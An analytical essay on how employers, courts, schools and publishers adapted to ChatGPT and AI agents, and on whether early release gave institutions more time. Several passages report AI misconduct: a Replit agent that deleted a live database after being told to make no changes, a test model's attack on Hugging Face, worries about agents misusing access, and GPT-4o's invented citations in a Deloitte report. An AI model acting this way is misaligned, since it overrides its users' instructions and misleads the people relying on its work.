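JPMorgan, the largest American bank, restricted ChatGPT in February 2023 under its ordinary rules on outside software, according to CBS News' *JPMorgan Chase bars employees from using ChatGPT*. *Wall Street Banks Are Banning Employee Use of AI Bot ChatGPT* (Rowe, 2023) lists Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo among the other banks that restricted it. These banks do not let staff use any outside program until they have vetted it, so ChatGPT was banned by default and the banks needed no new rule, just as judges could rely on Rule 11.

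JPMorgan's replacement came much sooner than Samsung's. In the summer of 2024 the bank released LLM Suite, which gave staff OpenAI's model inside software that the bank controlled. About 50,000 employees had access by late July, according to Fortune (2024). NBC DFW reported that Teresa Heitsenrether, the executive in charge of data, said the bank had not wanted its data to train other companies' models and could now use a model while keeping the data protected. In *LLM Suite named 2025 “Innovation of the Year” by American Banker* (2025), the bank attributes the project partly to employee demand.

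That took about 17 months. Both companies had the same worry, but JPMorgan bought a model and built safeguards around it, while Samsung set out to build the model too. Samsung therefore had to keep up with the best laboratories in the world, and its staff could compare its model with what they had at home.

JPMorganChase has loosened its rules on AI overall, but it has also added restrictions. In June 2026 it blocked Claude for its Hong Kong staff, after Goldman Sachs took a similar step in April (Crosman, 2026, *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*). In July it said it was advising employees to think twice about how they used AI (PYMNTS, 2026, *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage*). In August its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was trying to get large American companies to agree on a common approach to AI risk, according to two people who spoke to Almazora (2026,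 *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking*). If he succeeds, companies would be writing shared rules more than three and a half years after the first bans.

### What staff did without permission

The evidence on unapproved use comes from surveys, and companies with a commercial interest paid for most of them. Fishbowl, a social network for professionals, surveyed its own users in January 2023. Microsoft and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, surveyed office workers a year later, and the University of Melbourne ran a larger study with the consultancy KPMG. Gallup regularly surveys American employees about AI. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025).

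| Survey | When | Who answered | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishbowl | January 2023 | About 11,700 users of the network | Fishbowl |
| Microsoft and LinkedIn | February–March 2024 | 31,000 people in 31 countries | Microsoft, which sells AI tools to employers |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Late 2023 and 2024 | 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI | University economists, with Denmark's statistics office |
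| Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024–January 2025 | More than 48,000 people in 47 countries | KPMG, which sells advice on AI |
| Gallup | Spring 2025 | A national panel of US employees | Gallup, which sells workplace advice |

Two months after ChatGPT's release, 68% of the Fishbowl members who used it at work had not told their boss. In 2024, 78% of the AI users in Microsoft's survey were bringing their own tools to work, and only 39% had received AI training from their employer. Almost half of the employees in the Melbourne study admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, and 57% had hidden their use or presented AI's work as their own. Microsoft benefits if unapproved tools look alarming, and KPMG benefits if employers feel unprepared. But people usually understate their own rule-breaking, so it could be more common than the surveys found.

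Written rules were much less common than AI use. In the Melbourne study, 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Gallup found that 30% of American employees knew of general guidelines or a formal policy in 2025. That year, 40% used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 21% two years earlier. Some employees who did not report a policy may have worked for a firm that had one, like the teachers who did not know about their district's policy.

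The Danish study is the most independent of the five and the most useful for judging whether employers' decisions matter. Among workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots, 83% had used them, compared with 47% of other workers. By late 2024, 38% of the workers' employers had their own chatbots, and about 30% of the workers had taken training. Encouragement may not explain the whole 36-point gap, because employers who encourage AI may also be the ones whose staff would have used it anyway. But nearly half of the workers who were not encouraged still used the tools, which suggests that an employer's silence, or even a ban, affects how openly people use AI more than whether they use it.

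### Adoption by firms and by people

Companies appear to be adopting AI more slowly in official figures. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents across the business, up from 27% a year earlier.

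These figures can all be right. The Census Bureau counts a two-person plumbing firm and a national bank as one firm each, and most firms are tiny. McKinsey's figure covers only the largest companies, relies on people who chose to answer, and comes from a firm that sells help with AI. Neither measures employees' use of AI on their own phones, so an owner may truthfully report that the business does not use AI while the office manager writes every letter with it.

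Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that technology spreads slowly through institutions therefore fits the firms better than their staff. Samsung and JPMorgan took years to buy systems, connect them to company data and reorganise work, but their employees could use AI in a browser immediately, and the risk of a leak began then. McKinsey also found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profits, little changed from the year before, so the spread of agents had not yet brought a visible gain to many more firms.

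### Why checking lags behind writing

A company that allows AI still has to decide who checks the output. Before chatbots, the time it took to write something limited how much anyone had to read. AI has removed most of that limit by making writing much faster, but it has done little to speed up reading.

In July 2025, a report appeared that the consulting firm Deloitte had written for the Australian government, under a contract worth about A$440,000, on a system for penalising welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version that acknowledged the use of a GPT-4o model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations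 still stood. The decisive check came from an outsider who happened to know the field, whereas in the citation cases the law firms' opponents had a reason to check their work.

The best measurements come from software, because programmers keep records of who reviewed what. Programmers usually propose changes to a program in a pull request, which a colleague can comment on, approve or refuse. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. Some employers went further. Shopify, an e-commerce company, made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers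 who had not adopted it.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the order went out. It rose by about 12% when each developer started using the tools and kept rising with practice, until it had doubled after about nine months of use. This supports one part of OpenAI's claim, that people learn a technology by living with it. The company set no limit on spending on the tools, so He and colleagues regard the gain as an upper bound for the industry.

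Reviewing did not speed up in the same way. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold over early 2025 and the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold. If each person had gone on doing the same number of reviews, the share of pull requests that got one would have been

new share = old share × (growth in reviewers / growth in pull requests)

or a little under half the old share. The company's records allow a comparison.

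| Kind of review | Share before | Share expected by the formula | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 43% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 19% | 21% |

For reviews with a comment, the expected and actual figures nearly match. Each reviewer did about as much careful reviewing as before and handled some of the extra changes by approving them without comment. The share of changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so roughly nine times as many were not reviewed by a person. AI reviewers filled the gap, and the share of pull requests they looked at rose from about 19% to about 84%.

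Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But reversals reflect only faults that someone noticed soon enough to undo, and He and colleagues caution that their measures miss later defects and code that is hard to maintain. They also found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion. In effect, the rules had stayed the same while the amount of attention given to applying them had halved.

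Other evidence is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code, whereas He and colleagues found no increase. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI, and the rate for changes with such traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap vanished when the study weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for much of it. Among people the study calls fleet operators, the review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, and later fell below 30%.

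A company could hire more reviewers, require human review only for risky changes, or let staff submit less. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes are reviewed and how thoroughly, as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. arXiv similarly limited how many papers each author could submit.

### Hiring

A job application used to take an evening to write, so an employer could infer that someone who sent a letter tailored to the advertisement probably wanted the job and could probably write. A chatbot can now produce such a letter once the applicant pastes in the advertisement. LinkedIn told *The New York Times* in 2025 that it was handling about 11,000 applications a minute, 45% more than a year earlier.

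In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied how useful cover letters were to clients on Freelancer.com, a site for hiring people for small jobs. Before language models, clients paid attention to letters tailored to the job, and the workers who wrote them did better work. After the site introduced an AI writing tool, tailored letters became common and stopped predicting who would do the job well. Using a model of the market, Galdin and Silbert estimated that if letters carried no information, clients would hire workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions and on data from one site for short contracts, where a letter matters more than it does for someone with a long employment record.

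Employers who want to keep the cover letter can ban AI from it, but they can't tell who obeys, for the same reasons that universities couldn't. In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked applicants not to use AI assistants when applying, because it wanted to see their own interest in the company and their own writing. In July it began letting them use Claude to polish CVs and application answers they had already drafted. It still barred AI from live interviews, where somebody is watching, unless the interviewer said otherwise.

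Software weakened the supervision that remote interviews had seemed to provide. In early 2025 a student at Columbia University promoted a program that read coding questions off the screen and displayed answers the interviewer could not see. Applicants could also pretend to be someone else. In a survey of 3,000 candidates by Gartner, a research firm that sells advice to personnel departments, 6% admitted that they had posed as another person in an interview or had someone pose as them.

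Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in June 2025 that the company would bring back at least one round of in-person interviews to make sure that candidates knew the fundamentals. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that August that Cisco and McKinsey had also brought back some in-person interviews. These interviews are a form of supervised examination, with the same strengths and weaknesses. A candidate with a hidden earpiece may still get help, but the rule should last for years. Meeting in person favours people who live nearby or whose employer will give them a day off, and a small firm may not be able to pay for candidates' travel.

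Canva, an Australian design-software company, had expected candidates to solve coding problems without AI, but found that many used it anyway and that its own engineers used it every day. From June 2025 it expected candidates for technical jobs to use AI in the interview, and gave them harder and vaguer problems so that interviewers could see whether they understood and corrected the output. This tests the work people will actually do. But Canva will need new problems whenever a better model can solve the old ones unaided, so, unlike with most of the rules described here, it must plan to revise this one about as often as developers release models.

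### A rule that staff negotiated

Most employers wrote their AI rules alone, but American film and television studios negotiated theirs with the Writers Guild of America. The union went on strike on 2 May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Its demands included limits on AI, and the studios had offered annual meetings about technology in response. Under the agreement that ended the 148-day strike, AI cannot count as a writer and its text cannot count as source material. Studios must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material, and cannot force them to use AI tools. Writers may use these tools if the company agrees.

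The clause on source material matters most for pay. A writer who rewrites an existing script earns less than one who writes the first, and may have to share the credit. Without the clause, a studio could have had a chatbot produce a poor draft and then hired a writer to "rewrite" it at the lower rate. Under the agreement, the writer counts as the first writer even if the studio supplies a chatbot's draft, which removes most of the incentive to do this. That remains true however good the draft is, so the clause can keep protecting writers' pay as chatbots improve. It does not stop a studio from commissioning fewer scripts.

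The disclosure clause is weaker, because a writer can't easily tell that an outline came from AI if the studio doesn't disclose it. The agreement partly allows for this by requiring studios to meet the guild at least twice a year to discuss their use of AI. It also expired on 1 May 2026, so the two sides had to return to the subject within three years. Few of the rules in schools or courts had an end date. Unlike most office workers, writers also had a strong union and an employer that could not easily replace them for five months.

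### Agents inside company systems

The rules employers set in 2023 covered what people typed into AI tools. An AI agent can open a confidential file without anyone pasting it in, and can also send, change or delete it, so a limit of 1,024 bytes on each prompt would hardly restrict it.

An accident in July 2025 showed the limits of written instructions to AI agents. Jason Lemkin, an American investor in software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform, and had told it to make no more changes. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically keep the database used for development separate from the live one. An instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas this separation protects the live database from any model that lacks permission to access it. Employers already restrict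 their staff in a similar way, for example by not giving junior clerks access to the payroll.

Written guidance for agents is scarce even among programmers, who have used them longest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of AI-assisted pull requests in the open-source projects it studied came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing, and that most such pull requests closed without explicit review. The company described by He and colleagues did eventually have a rule, a permissive one that allowed some changes to go through AI review and automatic approval.

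Large companies are giving AI agents more to do. Chey Tae-won, chairman of the Korean conglomerate SK, has proposed "one agent per person" across the group. According to 서's *AI에게 일 맡기는 삼성…15개 계열사 보안 인력 확보전*, 15 Samsung affiliates began advertising for AI security specialists on 9 June 2026, the day Samsung had said it would open outside AI services to the whole group. The specialists' tasks would include writing usage standards, detecting abnormal behaviour by AI systems and responding to threats from agents. The hiring was driven partly by worries that agents could misuse their access rights.

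## Whether early release lengthened or shortened the time available

Schools, courts, publishers and employers changed their rules after November 2022, but that does not prove that ChatGPT's release caused the changes, or that a later release would have left these institutions worse off. The years just before ChatGPT offer a partial test. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, gave selected developers access to its much stronger successor, GPT-3, from June 2020, and dropped the GPT-3 waiting list in November 2021. So for more than three years institutions could read about language models, and eventually try one, while few of their pupils, lawyers or authors were using them.

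### Warnings before ChatGPT

Mike Sharples of Britain's Open University gave universities the clearest warning. Sharples (2022) recalled that he was thinking of ways to promote a book about computers as creative writers when he realised that students could use such programs to write their essays. His Twitter thread about it in May 2022 drew 43,000 engagements. In a June post for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2022), he had GPT-3 review an AI-written student essay. The review seemed reasonable on the surface, but it missed a fake reference and a made-up research study. In July, Sharples and Pérez y Pérez (2022) told academics in *Original essays written in seconds* that the technology cost pennies to use.

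Sharples also told The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, that he expected teachers and policymakers to say at first that they couldn't change anything, and then to look for software that detects AI essays. He thought such software was unlikely to work, except for checking citations and references. He was right about the detectors of the next few years, and about citations.

Sharples's thread prompted Danny Liu, who works on teaching at the University of Sydney, to publish the university's *Assessment and integrity in the age of essay-writing artificial intelligence*. It warned academics that the essay might disappear as a form of assessment, and an editor's note at the end revealed that GPT-3 had written almost all of it. Sydney later went further than most universities in rebuilding its assessment, so the early warning may have helped, but its two-lane policy took effect about three years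 after the thread.

Few if any universities seem to have rewritten their assessment rules before ChatGPT appeared, and many still hadn't nine months later. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT-Wary Universities Scramble to Prepare for New School Year* (2023) reported that during that year some professors banned the chatbot, others built it into their courses and many universities had no policy. But Sharples had given only six months' notice, and a university that takes two or three years to change its examinations could not have done much in that time.

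Publishers already had suspect papers in their journals. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2022), in *Flagging suspect publications and crowdsourcing post-publication reassessments*, noted that people had used text generators to produce fake scientific papers for more than a decade. They searched the literature for "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. They suspected that advanced language models had produced the phrases, but software that swaps words for synonyms to hide plagiarism would explain them at least as well.

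Guillaume Cabanac's team found about 30 papers with "tortured phrases" in one Elsevier journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, and then many more. Cabanac told Retraction Watch's *'Tortured phrases', lost in translation* (2021) that the journal had not even acknowledged the team's concerns. Elsevier then said that the editor had serious doubts about the peer review of over 400 papers in six special issues. The company treated the matter as a failure of one journal's reviewing, and outsiders built a tool for screening the whole literature. The big publishers issued general rules on AI in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release.

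Courts had the longest notice, since Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron published their warning about deepfakes in 2018. But in December 2024 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2024) described the committee's research on AI and deepfakes as two years old, so that research began around the time of ChatGPT's release, or a little later. Capra recognised the danger of fake videos in *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. But according to e-Discovery Team's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* (2024), he wanted to wait until courts "actually start dealing on a regular basis with deepfakes" before deciding whether a rule was necessary.

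Capra deliberately favored holding back until there was direct experience. In April 2025, Delfino (2025) sent the committee another proposal, which cited Chesney and Citron. The committee decided in May that no rule was needed yet (National Law Review) and declined again a year later (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026).

This is fairly good evidence that institutions don't usually act on a forecast alone, though Texas and California passed laws in 2019 against deepfakes meant to sway elections, before any such fake had decided one. ChatGPT was also free, needed no technical skill and wrote better than the original GPT-3, and institutions might have reacted to any of these changes. Its release in 2022 could shorten only the time institutions took to recognize the problem, which it plainly did. Public use got New York to act within weeks, but the state did not have a lasting policy for 45 months.

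### What early release adds and subtracts

Suppose that institutions start adapting on a date S and that a model too strong for their present rules arrives on a later date A. The time available is A − S. If a developer releases a weaker model early, institutions start x months sooner. But if the release also attracts rivals and money, the stronger model arrives y months sooner. The time available becomes

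(A − y) − (S − x) = (A − S) + (x − y)

Early release gave institutions more time only if it moved up the start of their preparations by more than it moved up the arrival of the technology they had to prepare for. If ChatGPT led schools to start adapting 18 months before another chatbot would have, and brought AI agents forward by 12 months, schools gained six months. If it brought agents forward by two years, they lost six months.

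We can't observe x or y, because both depend on what would have happened without the release. The evidence on Sharples and the judges suggests that x is not zero. In 2023, OpenAI and its critics argued mostly about y, and about whether a later arrival would have been more abrupt.

### The argument from unused computing power

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman preferred that AGI come soon, with slow progress afterwards, rather than late. One reason he gave, which the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, was that arriving sooner would leave "less of a compute overhang", meaning less computing power that exists but that developers aren't yet using to train and run AI.

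The reasoning depends on AI improving through both better methods and more chips. If researchers stop for several years while chipmakers carry on, the first laboratory to resume can train on far more compute than anyone used before. Suppose the compute a laboratory can afford doubles every year. After a five-year pause it could use 32 times as much, and society would get five years' progress in a single step. If developers had used each year's chips as they came, society would have had five smaller steps, with some time to adjust after each.

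In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander guessed at a further step in OpenAI's reasoning. He explained that if researchers have already found most of the easy improvements in method, anyone who wants a much stronger model has to buy a much bigger computer. Going from a $100 million machine to a $1 billion one takes a while, and people notice. If many easy improvements remain, an AI that is already clever might discover them itself and improve without anybody noticing.

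The overhang argument supports training models early, not releasing them to the public. A laboratory could use every chip it can get and show the results only to researchers, regulators and schools. Public release reduces the overhang only indirectly, by bringing in money for more training, which also makes stronger models arrive sooner. Compute was also far from fully used in 2023, since developers went on to spend many times more on it.

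AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* is the best attempt to find a past overhang, and it finds none. The researcher searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for a steady trend that something external interrupted, followed by rapid growth back to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to war production, and did not resume in earnest until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. The record then rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite return to the old trend and soon stalled again. The pause and recovery in fibre-optic cables looked more like the pattern, but the cause was technical, since the next generation of cable needed three changes to work together.

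AI Impacts also gave reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and the rules on genetic engineering stayed stricter after the 1974 moratorium than before it. Investors and talented people leave a field that a government has halted. The AI industry buys so many of the world's advanced chips that a pause in AI would slow progress in chips as well.

The search covered several hundred graphs, but most of those technologies never had a pause imposed from outside, so it provided few tests. Extra compute may also improve AI more directly than a better engine makes a car faster. AI Impacts still considered a hardware overhang a plausible result of a pause, though not the most likely one. Lovely also objected in early 2024, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand the supply of chips, that more chips would enlarge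 the overhang Altman had said he wanted to shrink. That casts doubt on how much the overhang argument guided OpenAI's decisions, but not on whether the argument is right.

### How ChatGPT sped up its rivals

Alexander's main complaint was that chatbots "burn timeline", because even a harmless product can bring dangerous ones closer. As evidence, he cited Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Its expected date for superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031 in a year. He thought that shift was an overreaction, and forecasters were also responding to what the models could do, which they would have learned eventually. But even a tenth of a 12-year shift is more than 14 months. If ChatGPT brought superintelligence that much closer, it would cancel a one-year head start.

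The evidence that the release changed what rivals did is firmer. Google had its own language models but had largely kept them from the public. After ChatGPT came out, Google's managers declared what the press called a "code red". Fortune (2025) wrote that Google teams had probably spent that holiday season racing to respond. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reported that Sundar Pichai later confirmed the intense pressure and credited OpenAI for launching first. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release.

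According to NDTV, Amodei said in 2026 that Anthropic had also held back an early version of Claude in 2022, for fear of setting off an arms race. It released Claude in March 2023, after the race had started, and had lost its chance of an early lead in the market. Helen Toner and her co-authors at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, treated the delay as a "costly signal", meaning a promise or action that requires the sender to give something up. Losing that chance made the delay credible, but the public gained little extra time because another company released its own model within months.

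At least two of OpenAI's rivals were holding back similar models when it launched ChatGPT, and both stopped doing so within four months, so y is probably greater than zero. This also suggests that x was real, because without OpenAI's move schools might have gone some time longer without having to deal with chatbots. Nobody can know how long the restraint would have lasted. Image generators were already attracting investors in the autumn of 2022, and some company with less to lose than Google might have released a chatbot in 2023 anyway. The faster growth that METR measured from 2024 is consistent with a race, but also with the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer.

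Alexander himself set out a reply for OpenAI's defenders. If careful developers are two years ahead, they can slow down only once, and they should wait to do so until models are dangerous, because safety researchers learn more from strong models than from weak ones. He doubted that the lead existed, because Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's a few months after those came out, and start-ups soon matched its image generator. The safety researchers he spoke to were already fully occupied with existing models.

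He also pointed out that a developer that wanted to let society adapt would release one model and wait for society to adjust before releasing another. OpenAI released GPT-4 fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, before New York's schools had reversed their response to ChatGPT. Competition has since influenced OpenAI's timing. In December 2025, as Google's Gemini gained ground, Altman declared a "code red" of his own, and Fortune reported that his memo promised a new reasoning model the following week.

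In 2023 OpenAI named "accelerating an unsafe race" as a reason to change its plans for continuous deployment. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki described the incentives of commercial and national competition as "hard to escape" and argued for an international body for that reason. Anthropic took a similar view in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause if safety measures lagged behind its models. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that holding back alone would help nobody if rivals carried on. If both companies are right, a single developer's choice of release date now has little effect on when strong models arrive, so early release may bring them forward by less today than it did in 2022.

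### Places where access came late

Italy came closest to an experiment. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI shut off ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after giving users more information and more control over their data.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries before and after Italy's block on ChatGPT. Their first study, of more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways round the block rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. Their later study, which covered over 36,000 users and also measured quality, had different results. Less experienced Italian programmers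 briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got slower at routine tasks.

Neither study measured adaptation by institutions, and four weeks was too short for a school system or a court to do anything different. The block is some evidence that a country gains little time by keeping a chatbot out, since many Italians were apparently back on it within days. The order did get OpenAI to make privacy changes in a month, faster than schools make almost any rule, because the authority was dealing with one company that wanted its users back.

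OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Hong Kong, yet the University of Hong Kong banned it from coursework in February 2023, as early as universities in places that had it. Students could still use it through a foreign connection, and staff could read the same news as everyone else. Because a release in one country alerts institutions in others, comparing countries with and without access cannot show what institutions would have done if ChatGPT had not been released anywhere.

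China kept foreign chatbots out and made its own developers wait. Its rules for public generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, about two weeks before Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened its chatbot to everyone. The rules were therefore in force before general use, which rarely happened in the West. But they applied to companies, and the education ministry issued its guidelines for pupils in May 2025, some 20 months after Baidu's launch. England's education department had published its first statement four months after ChatGPT's launch. The extra time apparently did little for Chinese schools, though England's statement was less detailed and Chinese pupils may have had less access to chatbots to begin with.

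### Giving some users a head start

Developers returned to restricted release in 2026, mainly because of the risk of hacking. On 7 April Anthropic published a document on the capabilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview. It did not intend to release the model to the public because it judged it too good at breaking into computer systems. It gave a group of technology companies access to the model under the name Project Glasswing. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, explains that this was meant to let defenders prepare before others had equally capable models. In September OpenAI similarly limited the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, Axios reported, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

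This is Toner's adaptation buffer in practice, and it suits software well. If a model finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker can use early access to write a repair, and everyone who installs the update is safer, whether or not they know about the model. No small group can make the necessary changes for all schools. If OpenAI had given ChatGPT to a hundred head teachers in the summer of 2022, they could have redesigned homework at their own schools but not at a hundred thousand others.

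The buffer was also short. On 30 June 2026, twelve weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Twelve weeks is long enough to repair many serious flaws, but for an institution that takes four years to adapt, it would only cut the exposed period from 48 months to about 45.

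Outsiders could hardly have planned around the buffer either, because a company or a hospital needs to know when it will end to decide what to fix first. Chatham House called the government's approach volatile after officials repeatedly changed their minds about the models. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) points to the lack of transparency in how officials evaluate and approve releases such as OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable.

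Narayanan objects to restriction in principle because he thinks it makes shocks "much more sudden when they do occur". On this view, people who have never dealt with a capability will be unprepared when it leaks or a rival copies it. That seems right where ordinary users have to learn new habits, as lawyers did with citations. It is less convincing for software flaws, where attackers might be the first to benefit from open access. The 2026 releases can't settle the disagreement yet, since nobody has published a comparison of how many attacks the head start prevented.

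### From chatbots to agents

Early release helps institutions most if what they learn from one generation of models still works on the next. Their rules against chatbots have had mixed success with agents. The rules that still work mostly control the person or the place rather than the model, such as supervised exams, a duty to check citations and a limit on how many papers an author may submit. Blocking one website, limiting what staff paste into a prompt and recording a student's clicks in an online course no longer work.

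In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI spreads in the way they describe, society will be better able to prepare for whatever follows. Sydney's experience gives this some support. Its staff had to give up trying to police AI in coursework, and that decision still makes sense now that the software can log in by itself. New York's record is less encouraging, since it waited a long time for a policy despite years of experience with chatbots.

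OpenAI does not claim that getting used to chatbots prepares society for everything. In November 2025 it described two schools of thought. In one, AI is a normal technology, and people and society will have a chance to adapt with the usual tools of public policy. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed humanity has never seen. OpenAI wrote that if this is hard to adapt to in the "normal way", typical regulation will probably not do much either, and developers would have to work closely with several governments, above all on bioterrorism and on AI that improves itself. It also expected daily life to feel "surprisingly constant" because the way people live has a lot of inertia. That prediction is sensible, but the same inertia could keep people from adjusting in time, as OpenAI is counting on them to do.

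The usual defence of early release is that real use revealed effects that no one could have forecast. OpenAI argued in 2023 that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made planning "in a vacuum" very difficult, and in 2025 it gave the effect on jobs as an example of something that had been hard to anticipate. Its own record supports this, since in 2019 it worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, but schools and courts first had trouble with homework and invented cases. Yet Sharples predicted the trouble with homework, and the failure of detectors, from a few experiments with GPT-3. Limited access was enough for him to foresee these problems, but it took mass use to make institutions act.

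### Harm that nobody can repair

Learning from use also does harm, equal to n × h if people need n bad experiences before they change their ways and each does harm h. Courts worldwide have recorded more than 2,000 decisions on AI-invented material. If each case wasted $10,000 of other people's time (an invented figure), the total would be about $20 million. The legal system can bear that, though lawyers and litigants are still learning. Learning this way is useless for an AI-assisted attack with a dangerous virus, where h could be millions of lives and even one attack is too many.

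Much of what institutions practised after 2022 was repair, which Bernardi and colleagues call remedy. Irreversible harm can't be repaired, so it can only be avoided or defended against. Schools and courts had some practice at this too, by supervising students in person and having clerks look up cited cases, but those habits don't transfer to a laboratory or a power grid. Project Glasswing, in which defenders worked on a danger before most people could cause it, probably comes closest to useful practice.

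Alexander described another way early progress might help, which he called the fire alarm argument. Some AI system would do something frightening but limited, and governments and laboratories would respond. It would be better for that to happen five years before the real danger than five months before. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an alarm of this sort, and it led the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to call for a slower pace. But the attack came from a model that OpenAI was still testing, so public release had nothing to do with the warning.

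In September 2026, Amodei asked for "an extra year or two" in "We Must Pace the Frontier". Some institutions could do a lot in that time, since JPMorgan and the Tenth Circuit each finished their changes in less than two years. But a federal rule on deepfakes would not take effect in that time unless the committee had already published its draft.
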